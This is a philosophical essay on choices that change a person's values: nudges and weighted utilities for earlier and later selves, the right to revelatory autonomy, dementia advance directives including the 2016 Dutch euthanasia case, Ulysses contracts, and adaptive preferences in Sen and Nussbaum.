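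The later Deborah knows nothing relevant that the present Deborah doesn't, since the present Deborah can already foresee both the illness and the love. The difference is that the later Deborah is attached to a child, and that attachment is a result of the choice. Harman's case is different because the morning after leaving her paper unfinished, she would have much the same ends as the night before, without a film to tempt her, so her later self was a good judge of how to pursue them. When a choice gives someone the ends by which they will later judge it, their gladness is much weaker evidence that they chose well.

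If Deborah waits, she will also love the child she has then and be glad she waited. As Harman observes about such cases, the same reasoning then supports both doing something and not doing it, and it can't be right both times. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, considers whether such gladness also makes parents' testimony about parenthood unreliable.

One might object that Deborah's case seems clear partly because of the child, who will fall seriously ill at forty, while Thaler and Sunstein's test concerns what is good for the person who chooses. Another of Harman's examples avoids this problem. Someone who likes their tendency to challenge authority considers joining the army reserves in peacetime. They know that the army would make them more respectful and that they would come to value the change. Harman denies that this gives them a good reason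 to join. This verdict is less obvious, because many people would like to be tougher and better organised. But someone who likes challenging authority can reasonably ask why they should defer to a future self who no longer likes it.

### Asking before as well as after

A natural repair is to count a nudge as legitimate only if the chooser, under ideal conditions, would approve of it both beforehand and afterwards. The happy parent and Deborah would both have said no beforehand, so both nudges fail this test. The nudger never actually has to ask, so the test can apply even to nudges that stop working once people notice them.

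Pettigrew rejects this repair too, using a case based on work by Krister Bykvist. In Unhappy Parent, someone values both lives highly, parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If they stay childless, they will keep these values. If they adopt, they will come to value their life as a parent at only 12 and the childless alternative at 8. They prefer parenthood both before and after adopting, so a nudge to adopt passes at both times. Yet it seems much better for them to stay childless, with a slight regret, than to lead a life they will hardly value.

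The present self might not approve of the nudge if they were told about the coming collapse. But if they rejected the nudge for that reason, they would be considering how much they will value each life as well as how much they value it now, which is what Pettigrew recommends.

### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew, who writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt, thinks that a person chooses on behalf of all the selves that make them up. He compares this to a state choosing for citizens who want different things. Each self has "local" utilities, which represent how much it values each possible life as a whole. To score a life, the chooser takes the selves who exist in it, multiplies each one's utility for that life by a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds the results. Pettigrew calls the total a "global" utility and says that people should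 use global utilities to decide.

In a hypothetical case, a childless person rates childlessness at 10 and parenthood at 4. Their later self will rate parenthood at 12 if they adopt, and will still rate childlessness at 10 if they don't.

| Invented example | Value of childlessness | Value of parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 10 | 4 |
| Later self, as a parent | not needed | 12 |
| Later self, still childless | 10 | not needed |

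Two cells need no number, because nobody who becomes a parent goes on to live the childless life, and the reverse. Let w be the weight on the present self, which leaves 1 − w for the later one. Then

childlessness = 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10

parenthood = 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w.

Parenthood scores higher than staying childless only if 12 − 8w is more than 10, so w must be below 0.25. With equal weights, parenthood scores 8 and the person should stay childless. With a weight of 0.1 on the present self, it scores 11.2 and they should adopt.

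Giving the present self some weight also deals with some of the cases that Paul and Sunstein found indeterminate. Suppose the later parent would rate parenthood at 10, so that the person would end up equally content either way. The present self's reluctance then decides the matter, because parenthood scores 4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w, which is less than 10 if the present self has any weight.

According to Pettigrew, a person chooses for all their selves, so they ought to give each one at least some weight, unless they find that self's values morally abhorrent. A vegetarian who now thinks that eating meat is wrong can ignore their earlier self's fondness for it. A person may owe more to an earlier self who made sacrifices for them, or to a later self who will bear most of the consequences. They are also permitted, but not required, to give less weight to selves they hardly recognise as themselves.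 These considerations conflict for someone deciding whether to adopt, because the later parent will live with the result for decades but may also seem like a stranger.

Burri (2022), in a review of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubts that this helps people much in practice. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, roughly because his present values are closer to him. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same argument, she should commit herself to the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. One can add a rule that better values get more weight, but the theory itself requires only that the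 weights sum to one. Burri's objection seems right, although she doubts that any other decision theory could do much better. In the invented example, the choice depends on whether w is below a quarter, and the person still has to decide whether it is.

Arif Ahmed has objected to the idea, which goes back to Parfit, that people may discount later selves who resemble them less. If people always favour their current selves, the weight they give each self shifts as they age, and others can exploit this. Suppose Fernando's agreement were not binding. Somebody could charge him £50 now to set up the donation and another £50 at retirement to cancel it, leaving him where he started but £100 poorer. Pettigrew answers that someone can be exploitable without being irrational. That is plausible for Fernando, who pays each time for something he wants. The answer is less reassuring when other people are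 trying to influence him, because they can wait until his weights suit them.

### Which nudges pass

Pettigrew then returns to judging a nudge by the chooser's utilities both before and after it happens, but uses global utilities instead of local ones. On this revised test, a nudge is legitimate if the chooser's global utilities favour it at both times. He checks both because people usually give most weight to their current self, so their global utilities can change too.

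He now gets the verdict he wants in Unhappy Parent. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, while childlessness scores 120, so the nudge fails.

The result for Happy Parent is more surprising. Pettigrew supposes that the person rates childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8 before adopting, and will rate parenthood at 128 afterwards. With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for childlessness. The nudge passes the new test before the adoption, and passes easily afterwards, when the person's ratings as a parent get even more weight. So the new test gives the same verdict as the original in the case that discredited the original, and Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge this person to adopt.

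His defence would be that the present self now agrees, because someone who gives their later self a quarter of the weight already has good reason to adopt and would see this if they did the sum. But 32 of the 38 points come from a self who will exist only if the person adopts. The comparison with a state choosing for its citizens is weak here, because most citizens exist whatever the state does. A government that counted these points would be like one that won a referendum by counting the votes of people who will move to the country only if the measure passes. The present self can give the later self less weight, but with these numbers it would need to keep about 97 per cent for itself to block the nudge.

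The result also depends on whether 128 for the parent means the same as 128 would for the childless person. A utility scale represents how one self ranks its options and how strongly it prefers some to others. If we halve all of the later parent's numbers, that parent will still make the same choices, but parenthood in the invented example would score 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w and could never get the higher score. So the sums are meaningless unless the selves share a scale, and we can't derive one from their choices alone.

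Pettigrew's book has a chapter on this problem. One method it examines, the Zero-One Rule, sets each self's worst option at 0 and best at 1. If parenthood and childlessness were the only options, this would reverse both of his verdicts. The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at every stage, so parenthood would score 1 and childlessness 0, and the nudge would pass. In Happy Parent, parenthood would score 0 for the present self and 1 for the later one, for a total of 1 − w, while childlessness would score 1, so the nudge would fail. The rule goes wrong because it assumes that each self has the same amount at stake, and the trouble in Unhappy Parent is that the person comes to value everything less. One could instead use something that matters equally to both selves, such as being free of toothache, as a common unit. That might give a rough comparison, but it would have to be accurate to within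 about a fifth to tell 99 from 120.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argues that what is good for a person depends on how they feel about a life while leading it, and that their opinion of a life they have not led is irrelevant. He imagines someone who will wish they were single if they marry, and will wish they were married if they stay single. They will regret either choice, so a test of whether they are glad afterwards would rule out nudging them in either direction. Bykvist would instead have them compare how content they would be with marriage when married and with single life when single.

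On a simple reading, this means comparing 12 with 120 in Unhappy Parent and 128 with 12 in Happy Parent, which gives the same verdicts as Pettigrew without having to choose weights. This is an attractive view of what is good for a person, but it seems too permissive as a rule for nudging people. In the invented example it favours parenthood by 12 to 10, and the present self's low opinion of parenthood makes no difference. A government could then steer people into any life they would come to like slightly better than the one they have chosen.

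Pettigrew's own test is hard for a nudger to meet. A government would have to know how much weight its citizens give to their later selves, and people seldom discuss this. It could try to infer the weights from their past choices and from what they say. For example, someone who says they don't recognise themselves in the parent they would become probably gives that parent little weight. Often people have never thought about it and have no settled weights. Pettigrew would then allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence that they would have chosen weights that support it.

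Suppose that they would have chosen weights that favour childlessness, and the government nudges them to adopt anyway. Many liberals think autonomy requires only that people endorse their ends after thinking about how they came by them. The happy parent does, so on this view the nudge does not violate their autonomy. Pettigrew concludes that it is still wrong, because governments should not use their power to shape what citizens want, just as they should not put party propaganda into schools. If he is right, reflective endorsement after the fact does not make an influence legitimate. His explanation fits governments well, but it is less useful for judging the influence of the mother who wants grandchildren.

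### The right to revelatory autonomy

Akhlaghi's *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy* discusses interference by mothers, brothers and friends in a person's choices. In one example, Adam is thinking of becoming a parent and his brother Charlie considers trying to stop him. Charlie may know what it was like to hold his own baby, but Adam might feel dread where Charlie felt joy. Even if Charlie could predict how Adam would feel, he would not know whether to serve Adam's present interests or his later ones. Akhlaghi concludes that Charlie can't justify interfering by appealing to Adam's interests or expected utility.

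Akhlaghi proposes instead that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", a right to decide for themselves whether to find out who they would become through a transformative choice. The right belongs to the present self, and a later self has it only over the choices it will face. He bases the right on the value of making oneself. People can see their lives as their own partly because they made choices like these, even if they couldn't foresee the results. The idea comes from Paul's suggestion that people can choose for the sake of discovery. It works better as the basis for a right than as a reason for choosing, because people can have a right to decide something without having a good reason for what they decide.

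Other people then have a duty not to interfere, and the duty is stronger the more likely a choice is to change a person's core values. Interfering with someone's decision to go to university takes much more justification than interfering with their decision to try a cheeseburger for the first time. The duty has limits, so anyone may stop a person who wants to go on a killing spree to find out who they would become. More controversially, Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference, because someone can argue too early or too forcefully, or pretend to know what the experience would be like for the other person. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, he allows that people may sometimes give advice when asked, for example by supplying facts.

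Akhlaghi asks only about preventing a transformative choice, while the happy parent's government brings one about. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, accepts Akhlaghi's right and adds a right not to undergo transformative experiences. He imagines Samuel, a strong seventeen-year-old student who could enter university a year early. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to go instead of finishing school, even if going would make him happier. His reason is that people have made themselves who they are through earlier choices and are entitled to stay that way. On this view, a person who prefers to be childless can object to pressure to adopt without showing that they would dislike being a parent.

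This right also has limits. Bullies may lose it, because their way of being violates other people's rights. Another of Silver's cases is Sarah Connor in *The Terminator*, whose future son will save humanity from machines. If a man from the future asked her to have the child, perhaps she ought to agree, but Silver thinks demanding it might still wrong her.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, agree with Akhlaghi that people interfere too readily in such choices, but they see no need for a new right to explain it. They argue that his account deals with what nobody can know in advance no better than its rivals do. One of his examples seems to support this. He says friends may stop someone from cutting off the lower half of their body just to see what it is like, because they may protect a friend from gratuitous harm. But to call it gratuitous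 harm, they must already have a view about how the experience would turn out for that person. If they can judge this case in advance, they can presumably judge some less extreme ones too.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald also argue that the right covers the wrong choices, because it cannot hold for many that would transform people and would hold for many that probably wouldn't. An ordinary right to run one's own life might serve the same purpose, and nobody would first have to establish whether a choice is transformative. Akhlaghi objects that a general right to autonomy leaves it unclear whether to respect the present or the later self. But one could reply that the decision belongs to whoever faces it, whether it is about adopting a child or what to eat.

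Silver's version has a further difficulty once the nudge has worked. He bases people's right to stay as they are on their having made themselves that way, and the happy parent did so only with the government's help, so they might seem to have a weaker claim to their new values than they had to the old ones. Yet it would be outrageous for the government to nudge them into giving up the child, even if it could also restore their old contentment with childless life. It would be unfair to the child, but the parent also seems to have a complaint of their own, which is hard to explain if people are entitled to keep only the values they acquired without help.

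## Dementia patients whose present wishes contradict an earlier directive

People who foresee a change in their values sometimes try to stop their later selves from acting on the new ones. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit estates and expects to lose his ideals. He signs a document that will automatically give the estates to the peasants, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke the document.

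Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it. Parfit allows for exceptions when something clouds their judgment. If a friend has promised never to give you cigarettes, you don't release your friend from the promise by begging for one, because you are asking as an addict. But the Russian is now a middle-aged cynic with a clear head. If his wife accepts that such a man can normally cancel a promise, Parfit argues, she can believe she is still bound only if he is in some sense not the person she made it to.

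On Parfit's view, staying the same person consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. A wife can therefore divide her husband's life into successive selves, as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union. If she made him a promise when he was young, that young man is gone and cannot release her from it, just as a dead friend couldn't release her from a promise to help his children. Parfit claims only that his theory of identity makes this more plausible, not that it follows from the theory.

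In Derek Parfit's example, a young Russian nobleman plans to give away the land he will inherit, and he asks his wife to promise to hold him to the plan even if he later changes his mind. If she keeps her promise, he loses his land, whereas people who sign directives about their care in dementia may be giving up years of life that they would later enjoy.

### Dworkin's case for the earlier self

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik got to know Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to suppose that Margo had once signed an advance directive, a written instruction about her care for when she could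 no longer decide. In it, she refused life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and she now needs such treatment, perhaps antibiotics for pneumonia.

Dworkin would follow the directive Margo signed. His argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out, depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are in having good experiences and avoiding bad ones. They expire when the experience is no longer available, so there is no point in giving an adult the dolls she wanted as a child if she wouldn't enjoy them. Critical interests are in having what one cares about come true, whether or not one is there to feel it. A sailor who loves his wooden boat wants it to survive, and other people can still look after it for his sake after he dies. Margo's wish not to end her life with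 dementia is a critical interest. According to Dworkin, she still has this interest although she no longer understands it, and it matters more than her enjoyment of painting.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, also argues from autonomy. He thinks we let people make choices that are bad for them because autonomy lets them shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. That people usually know their own interests best can't be the only reason, since we let people smoke who themselves think they shouldn't, and we let a patient turn down treatment so that someone else can have it. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general ability to shape their life in this way, so Dworkin argues that their present choices no longer have the authority of a competent person's choices. (Others still owe them good care, and what they want is relevant to what is good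 for them.) But they had this ability when they signed the directive, and how a life ends is part of its shape. Dworkin calls the right to have such past decisions respected "precedent autonomy".

Dworkin accepts that if a patient now pleads for treatment they refused years ago, respect for their autonomy requires us to deny it. He allows that we may find this inhumane and treat the patient anyway, but he thinks we should then admit that we are violating their autonomy. His argument assumes that Margo is still the person who signed the directive. If serious dementia replaces one person with another, he says, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions.

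### Dresser's case for the present patient

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, has argued since 1986 that doctors should consider the patient's present interests. Whoever decides for Margo can affect only the rest of her life, so Dresser sees no use in serving interests Margo no longer has. The sailor's boat partly answers this, because it shows that people can satisfy a past wish. But preserving the boat doesn't harm the sailor, who is dead and has no new interests. Letting Margo die would deprive her of every afternoon of painting she has left. The example shows that her old wish can carry some weight, but not that it should outweigh her life.

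Dresser also suggests that the psychological change may be so great that the patient is a different individual, a possibility Dworkin rules out. One person has no right to decide that another should go without treatment. Parfit used a similar idea to support the opposite conclusion, that the Russian's wife is still bound by her promise because her husband has become someone else. The two arguments are compatible, because a promise to one man may oblige her to keep some land from another but could hardly oblige her to let him die.

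Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the directive could still have authority even if Margo is a new individual. They thought that someone who turns into a being that is no longer a person keeps "something like a property right" over that being, much as people can decide what happens to their corpse. This seems hard to accept, because a corpse can't be happy and loses nothing when others carry out the dead person's wishes.

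Dresser also objects that when Margo signed her directive, she did not know what her life with dementia would be like. (Prospective parents have the same problem, but they can at least ask people who have been through it.) *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, an essay defending Dworkin, replies that people constantly make decisions without knowing how things will turn out, and that it would be paternalistic to ignore Margo's decision for that reason. She may also have cared more about her critical interests than about how dementia would feel.

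Which of them is right depends on why Margo signed. If she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was wrong about a fact, and her happiness undermines the directive. If she refused it because she could not bear the thought of being unable to recognise her friends, however cheerful she might be, her happiness does not undermine it. She might have signed the same form for either reason, so people who write directives should also write down their reasons.

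Dresser thinks directives have some value, but she argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard one that would hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018), she adds that society's duty to protect people living with disabilities is a further reason to limit the power of directives over people with dementia. Her position leaves much undecided about when doctors should disregard a directive. Pettigrew's method of weighing selves could give weight to both the earlier and the present Margo, but somebody else would have to choose the weights because she no longer can.

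### Jaworska on what patients can still value

Dworkin and Dresser disagree about how much a patient's present interests matter. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska argues that Dworkin also underestimates what interests these patients can have. She rejects his premises that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy.

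Jaworska argues in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Dworkin mistakenly treats two abilities, holding values and acting on them, as a single capacity for autonomy. Dementia can destroy the ability to act on values while leaving much of the ability to hold them. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care about her family or believe in helping others, but be too forgetful and confused to do much about it. Suppose she once valued her independence most and insisted that nobody should prolong her life with dementia. She no longer cares about independence, but her family still matters to her. On Jaworska's view, that value has the authority to guide her care, and whoever decides for her should do the planning she can't.

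This doesn't give authority to everything a patient wants. A man with dementia might badly want a new truck without seeing that it would use up the money he wants his grandchildren to have. Someone who talks him out of it, or even refuses to buy it, is helping him live by his own values.

Jaworska's account seems better than Dworkin's for patients like these. Many people need help to act on their values, and it would be strange if a woman lost her say over her life because she couldn't remember how to telephone her daughter. The account's implications for Margo are less clear. She may take pride in her pictures, or she may simply like putting paint on paper, and she could be happy in either case.

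Seana Shiffrin argues that anyone who can still make choices and control their own experience has a kind of autonomy that deserves protection, even if no deeper values lie behind the choices. Jaworska makes a different argument for patients who no longer value anything, comparing what the earlier self and the present patient each stand to lose. The earlier self has a serious interest in the story of her life, but a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to a life that otherwise went well. The present patient would lose her life if the directive were followed.

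Jeff McMahan agrees that the two selves may have little psychological connection, but he would follow the earlier self's wishes because her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. He also assumes that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in going on living, which is a lot to assume about somebody as happy as Margo.

### The Dutch case of 2016

Doctors have to find out what a patient wrote and how she feels, which philosophers can stipulate in Margo's case. In April 2016 a Dutch nursing-home doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, relying on an earlier written request. Dutch law has allowed euthanasia since 2002 if the doctor meets due-care requirements and reports the death. A written request can replace a spoken one when a patient can no longer express their will. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees (RTE, their Dutch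 initials) check the reports.

The RTE's published judgment, *Decisionally incompetent patient without a clear advance directive*, gives the facts. The woman first requested euthanasia shortly before her diagnosis and renewed the request about a year before her death. In both versions she said that she did not want to live in an institution for people with dementia, as her mother had. In the first, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still somewhat competent to decide. In the second, she wanted it "when I myself think the time is ripe" and trusted that doctors would perform it at her request.

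As her illness got worse, she often said she wanted to die, and soon began to add "But not now." When her general practitioner explained euthanasia to her, she thought it was going too far. He then reminded her that she might have to go into a nursing home, and she answered, "All right, maybe then." Seven weeks before her death she moved into one, where she was frightened, restless and often in despair. The doctor there concluded that she no longer understood the word "euthanasia". She still told carers she wanted to die, but several times when the subject came up, she said it was not that bad yet.

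Two independent doctors agreed that the conditions for euthanasia were met. The doctor performing it put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her, because she thought the woman would probably refuse it. During the lethal injection, the woman sat up. Her family held her, and the doctor quickly finished the procedure. In a workshop for doctors who advise on euthanasia, Pans (2022) left open whether the woman was resisting or had been startled.

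The committee accepted that the doctor could reasonably think the woman was suffering unbearably, but it found her written request ambiguous. She might have meant it to replace a spoken request, or expected to make a spoken request herself when the time came. Because the woman's life was at stake, the committee thought the doctor should have taken the more cautious reading. It also criticised the hidden sedative and said the doctor should have stopped when the woman sat up.

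The committee's reading is a problem for anyone who defends the doctor on Dworkin's grounds. Dworkin gives authority to what the earlier self decided. If this woman decided to leave the timing to her later self, a doctor who chose the time for her was not carrying out that decision.

Prosecutors took the doctor to court in what the RTE's *Annual Report 2019* (2021) describes as the first criminal trial of a doctor for euthanasia since the 2002 Act. They asked for a murder verdict but no punishment. DutchNews.nl's *Doctor in euthanasia case guilty of murder, public prosecutor says* (2019) reports that they did not doubt her good intentions but thought she should have talked more with the patient about her wish to die. The judges acquitted her in September 2019. According to DutchNews.nl's *Doctor who euthanised patient with severe dementia is not guilty of murder* (2019), they held that she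 did not have to verify the wish with a patient who could not respond, and they approved of the sedative because it had made the patient as comfortable as possible.

The procurator general then took the case to the Supreme Court to clarify the law. In April, the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal and set out when a doctor may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia. The patient must have specifically requested euthanasia for a situation where advanced dementia leaves them unable to express their will. Doctors may interpret the request using other evidence of what the patient intended, and need not stick to its wording. The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, which can be true even if dementia is their only illness. The doctor has reason to consult two independent doctors instead of the usual one. A doctor who expects the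 patient to behave unpredictably may give medication beforehand.

The Court also held that a patient's words or behaviour can rule out euthanasia if they show that the patient's condition is not the one described in the request. A medical disciplinary tribunal had given the doctor a warning, partly because it saw no room to interpret the woman's written request. The Court set that decision aside, but this had no legal effect for the doctor, according to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020).

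The RTE revised its guidance in November 2020. Under its *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, a supplement to its code of practice, if a patient can no longer express their will, the doctor does not have to ask whether they currently want to die. The doctor can treat an objection as withdrawing the request only if the patient made it while still competent, but must still consider a later objection as evidence of the patient's condition.

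This division gives the earlier self authority over the request and treats the later self's words as evidence. It is hard to apply here because the woman's general practitioner could not say exactly when she lost the ability to decide about euthanasia, only that it happened some time in her last year. She began saying "not now" around the same time. Whether she was changing her mind or only showing how she felt may depend on whether she could still make that decision when she said it.

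The RTE's *EuthanasieCode* (2026), in force from January 2026, gives the present patient more protection than earlier versions. Doctors still don't have to ask about a current wish to die, but they must try to communicate meaningfully with the patient about the plan to perform euthanasia. If the suffering comes from the situation the patient described in advance, the doctor must be able to infer from the patient's consistent behaviour that this suffering is now unbearable. Clear statements or consistent behaviour that contradicts the request can show that the situation the patient foresaw has not arisen.

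A Dutch doctor could therefore not give Margo euthanasia, even if she had clearly asked for it in advance, because she is not suffering. Her imagined directive only refuses treatment, which is a different legal matter. Dutch law in effect requires both a decision by the earlier self and suffering by the later one, so it doesn't fully follow either Dworkin or Dresser. Euthanasia based on an earlier written request is also rare. In its annual report for 2025, the RTE recorded 499 reports of euthanasia for dementia, and 492 of those patients could still decide for themselves. It judged eleven cases that year in which a written request replaced a spoken one.

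### Ulysses contracts and predicted choices

Some psychiatric patients write directives for an illness from which they expect to recover. Someone with bipolar disorder may, while well, ask doctors to treat their next manic episode even if they refuse treatment at the time. Such a directive is called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without steering towards them. As in the dementia cases, a later self objects to an earlier self's instruction.

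But the person with bipolar disorder will probably be well again in a few months, and can then say whether the doctors did the right thing. If they think the treatment was worse than the episode, they can cancel the contract. They may also have had several episodes before signing it, whereas nobody who writes a dementia directive has had advanced dementia, so Dresser's objection about knowledge has much less force against the contract.

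A patient's approval after treatment is also better evidence than the happy parent's, because the government's nudge produced the parent's love for the child, whereas successful treatment mostly restores values the patient held when they signed the contract. This is less reassuring for someone who has come to see the person they are during an episode as their real self. They could object that the contract counts only the wishes they have outside episodes.

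Dworkin tries to support precedent autonomy with a case that involves recovery. A Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions has an accident and pleads for one. If he is competent when he pleads, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But suppose the accident has deranged him, and he will recover his senses and be appalled if he gets the blood. Dworkin thinks the transfusion would then violate his autonomy. The man would regret the transfusion in both cases, so Dworkin concludes that the decision should depend on whether he was competent when he asked for it. The expected regret only confirms that he had not changed his mind before the accident.

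The comparison shows that future regret is not enough to override a plea, but it leaves open whether the prospect of recovery matters. One could agree with Dworkin about both versions of the Witness and think that the document binds doctors in the second because its author would regain competence. Margo will not regain hers, so if doctors give her antibiotics, she will never be appalled that they did, and will probably go back to her painting.

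Dworkin's view also creates a problem for Ulysses contracts. A patient may most want doctors to step in at the start of an episode, before the patient has spent their savings, but the patient may still be competent then. By Dworkin's reasoning about the Witness, a competent refusal would cancel the contract when it could help most.

Most people with dementia have left no instruction that fits their situation, so others have to guess what they would have wanted. Some bioethicists have proposed software to help, often called a patient preference predictor, and one version would train a language model on a patient's own emails, messages and other writing. This would be a new way to apply what lawyers call substituted judgment, in which a surrogate tries to make the decision the patient would have made if able. An obvious objection is that if Margo wrote all the emails before her illness, even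 a perfect prediction would show her doctors only what her earlier self would have chosen. Similarly, an AI system that never updated its first estimate of a user's values would keep acting on that estimate after the user had changed. Dworkin sides with the earlier self, but his theory gives such software limited support. He thinks precedent autonomy protects only decisions that people actually made, and that a guess about what would suit their character is at most evidence about their best interests. Margo's doctors would then have to weigh the prediction against other evidence of what is good for her, including how much she enjoys her days.

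## Adaptive preferences: widows in 1944 Bengal who reported little ill health

Dresser would have doctors treat Margo because she still enjoys her life. Economists who study poverty have been warier of this kind of evidence, since people who have always had very little often say they are fine. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people living near Calcutta how they rated their health. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. The economist Amartya Sen later used them to argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are doing.

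The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives Sen's figures in *Women and Human Development*. Of the widowers, 45.6 per cent called their health "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent". Yet widows in India tend to have especially poor nutrition and basic health. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation complain less about it, and that "the utilitarian calculus gives sanctity to that distortion". A health service that sent its doctors where people complained most would have heavily favoured the widowers.

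### What the widows' answers can show

The widowers were about eighteen times as likely as the widows to report ill health, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But somebody would have to examine the same women to find out how many of them were wrong about their health. Nussbaum relies instead on what is generally true of Indian widows, but the widows who answered in 1944 had just lived through a famine and may have been unusually tough. She adds that the widowers may account for part of the gap, because a man whose wife has always looked after him may feel unusually sorry for himself after she dies.

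None of the widows called their health "indifferent", which favours Sen's explanation. Whether someone is ill is largely a question of fact, but calling one's health "indifferent" means judging that it falls short of some standard. Widows with very low standards would be unlikely to make that judgement.

But a woman may say she is well for several reasons. She may not know that her tiredness is a symptom, she may know but have stopped minding, or she may mind a great deal but not want to tell a stranger conducting a survey. Nussbaum notes that women living under oppression often say something very different to people they trust. Only the woman who has stopped minding has clearly adapted her preferences, and the percentages don't show how many women had done so.

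By 2004, older widows in India no longer reported less illness than older widowers. *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India* (Agrawal and Keshri, 2014) used a national survey from that year and found illness to be 13 per cent more common among the widows, although they were much less likely to seek treatment. Widows also remain worse off in other ways. *Widowhood, gender and disadvantage in India* (James, Sadhu and Bloom, 2025) reports that in 2017–18, among people aged 45 and over, a higher share of widows than of widowers did not work.

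Deaths are harder to misreport than illness. According to *Widow and Widower Mortality in India* (2024), widows aged 25 to 59 have a slightly lower risk of death relative to married women than widowers have relative to married men. The two comparisons have different baselines, so they don't show that widows are healthier than widowers, but the widowers who reported ill health in 1944 may really have been ill. The study also found that widows in this age group survived less well where gender norms were more conservative.

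Sen raised a similar puzzle about Indian states: people in Kerala live longer than people in Bihar but report more illness. S. V. Subramanian and colleagues responded with national survey data showing that poorer Indians reported worse health, as we would expect if self-reports track illness at all. Self-reports therefore seem useful in general, but risky for comparing groups with very different expectations about health.

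Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, explains that limiting one's desires to what seems feasible can be sensible because it prevents much disappointment. But an underfed woman is still underfed even if she is content with her meals, and her modest wishes may also leave her worse off. Sen describes household members as both cooperating and bargaining, and argues that a member who values her own well-being less tends to get a worse deal. A woman who asks for little may therefore get little, which would give her even less reason to expect more.

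Sen also distinguishes a person's well-being from their "agency", which includes pursuing goals other than their own well-being. A mother who eats last so that her children have enough may be doing what she thinks is right. Other people should respect her reasons without concluding that she has had enough to eat.

### What makes an adapted preference suspect

Nearly everyone wants less than they once did, usually without harm, so philosophers have tried to say what is wrong with the preferences that worry Sen. They disagree about the Deferential Wife, a character Thomas Hill invented in "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973). She moves wherever her husband's job takes them and wears the clothes he likes. She has few interests of her own and ranks them below his. She agrees with feminists that women are as able as men, but she believes a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is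 proud of doing it well.

The social theorist Jon Elster would ask how she came to believe this. His model in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is the fable of the fox who wants some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they are sour. Elster distrusts the fox's new preference because the fox neither chose the change nor noticed it. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. For example, someone who can no longer afford wine might try to become interested in tea.

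Hill doesn't describe the wife's past, so we can imagine several. Suppose she wanted to be an engineer, no college would take her, and over the years she came to find bridges boring without ever asking herself why. She is then in the fox's position. But suppose she saw at twenty that marriage was the only life open to her and worked hard at learning to love it. Elster would not object to her preference, although her options were just as narrow. Or suppose her parents brought her up to serve and she never wanted anything else. She never had to give up something she wanted, so Elster's account doesn't seem to cover her.

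This is a serious gap because, as Nussbaum observes, most of the interesting cases involving women are of this last kind. John Stuart Mill had argued in *The Subjection of Women* that men wanted willing wives, not just obedient ones, and so used the whole of women's education to teach them submission.

Nussbaum also thinks Elster condemns too much. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off. Nussbaum herself wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people who dream of playing professional basketball find that they are too short. They all lost these wishes without planning to, once they noticed they could not fulfill them.

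According to Nussbaum, Elster needs an account of which goods people have a right to, and she supplies one with her list of central capabilities. These are things every person should be able to do and be, such as having enough to eat, being safe from violence and having some control over their surroundings. It therefore matters if people stop wanting clean water or equal pay, but not if they stop wanting to be basketball stars, which nobody has a right to be. Jayamma, a woman Nussbaum met in India, worked at a brick kiln, where she carried heavier loads than the men for less money. Her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children. She thought this was just the way things were and didn't spend time wishing for anything else.

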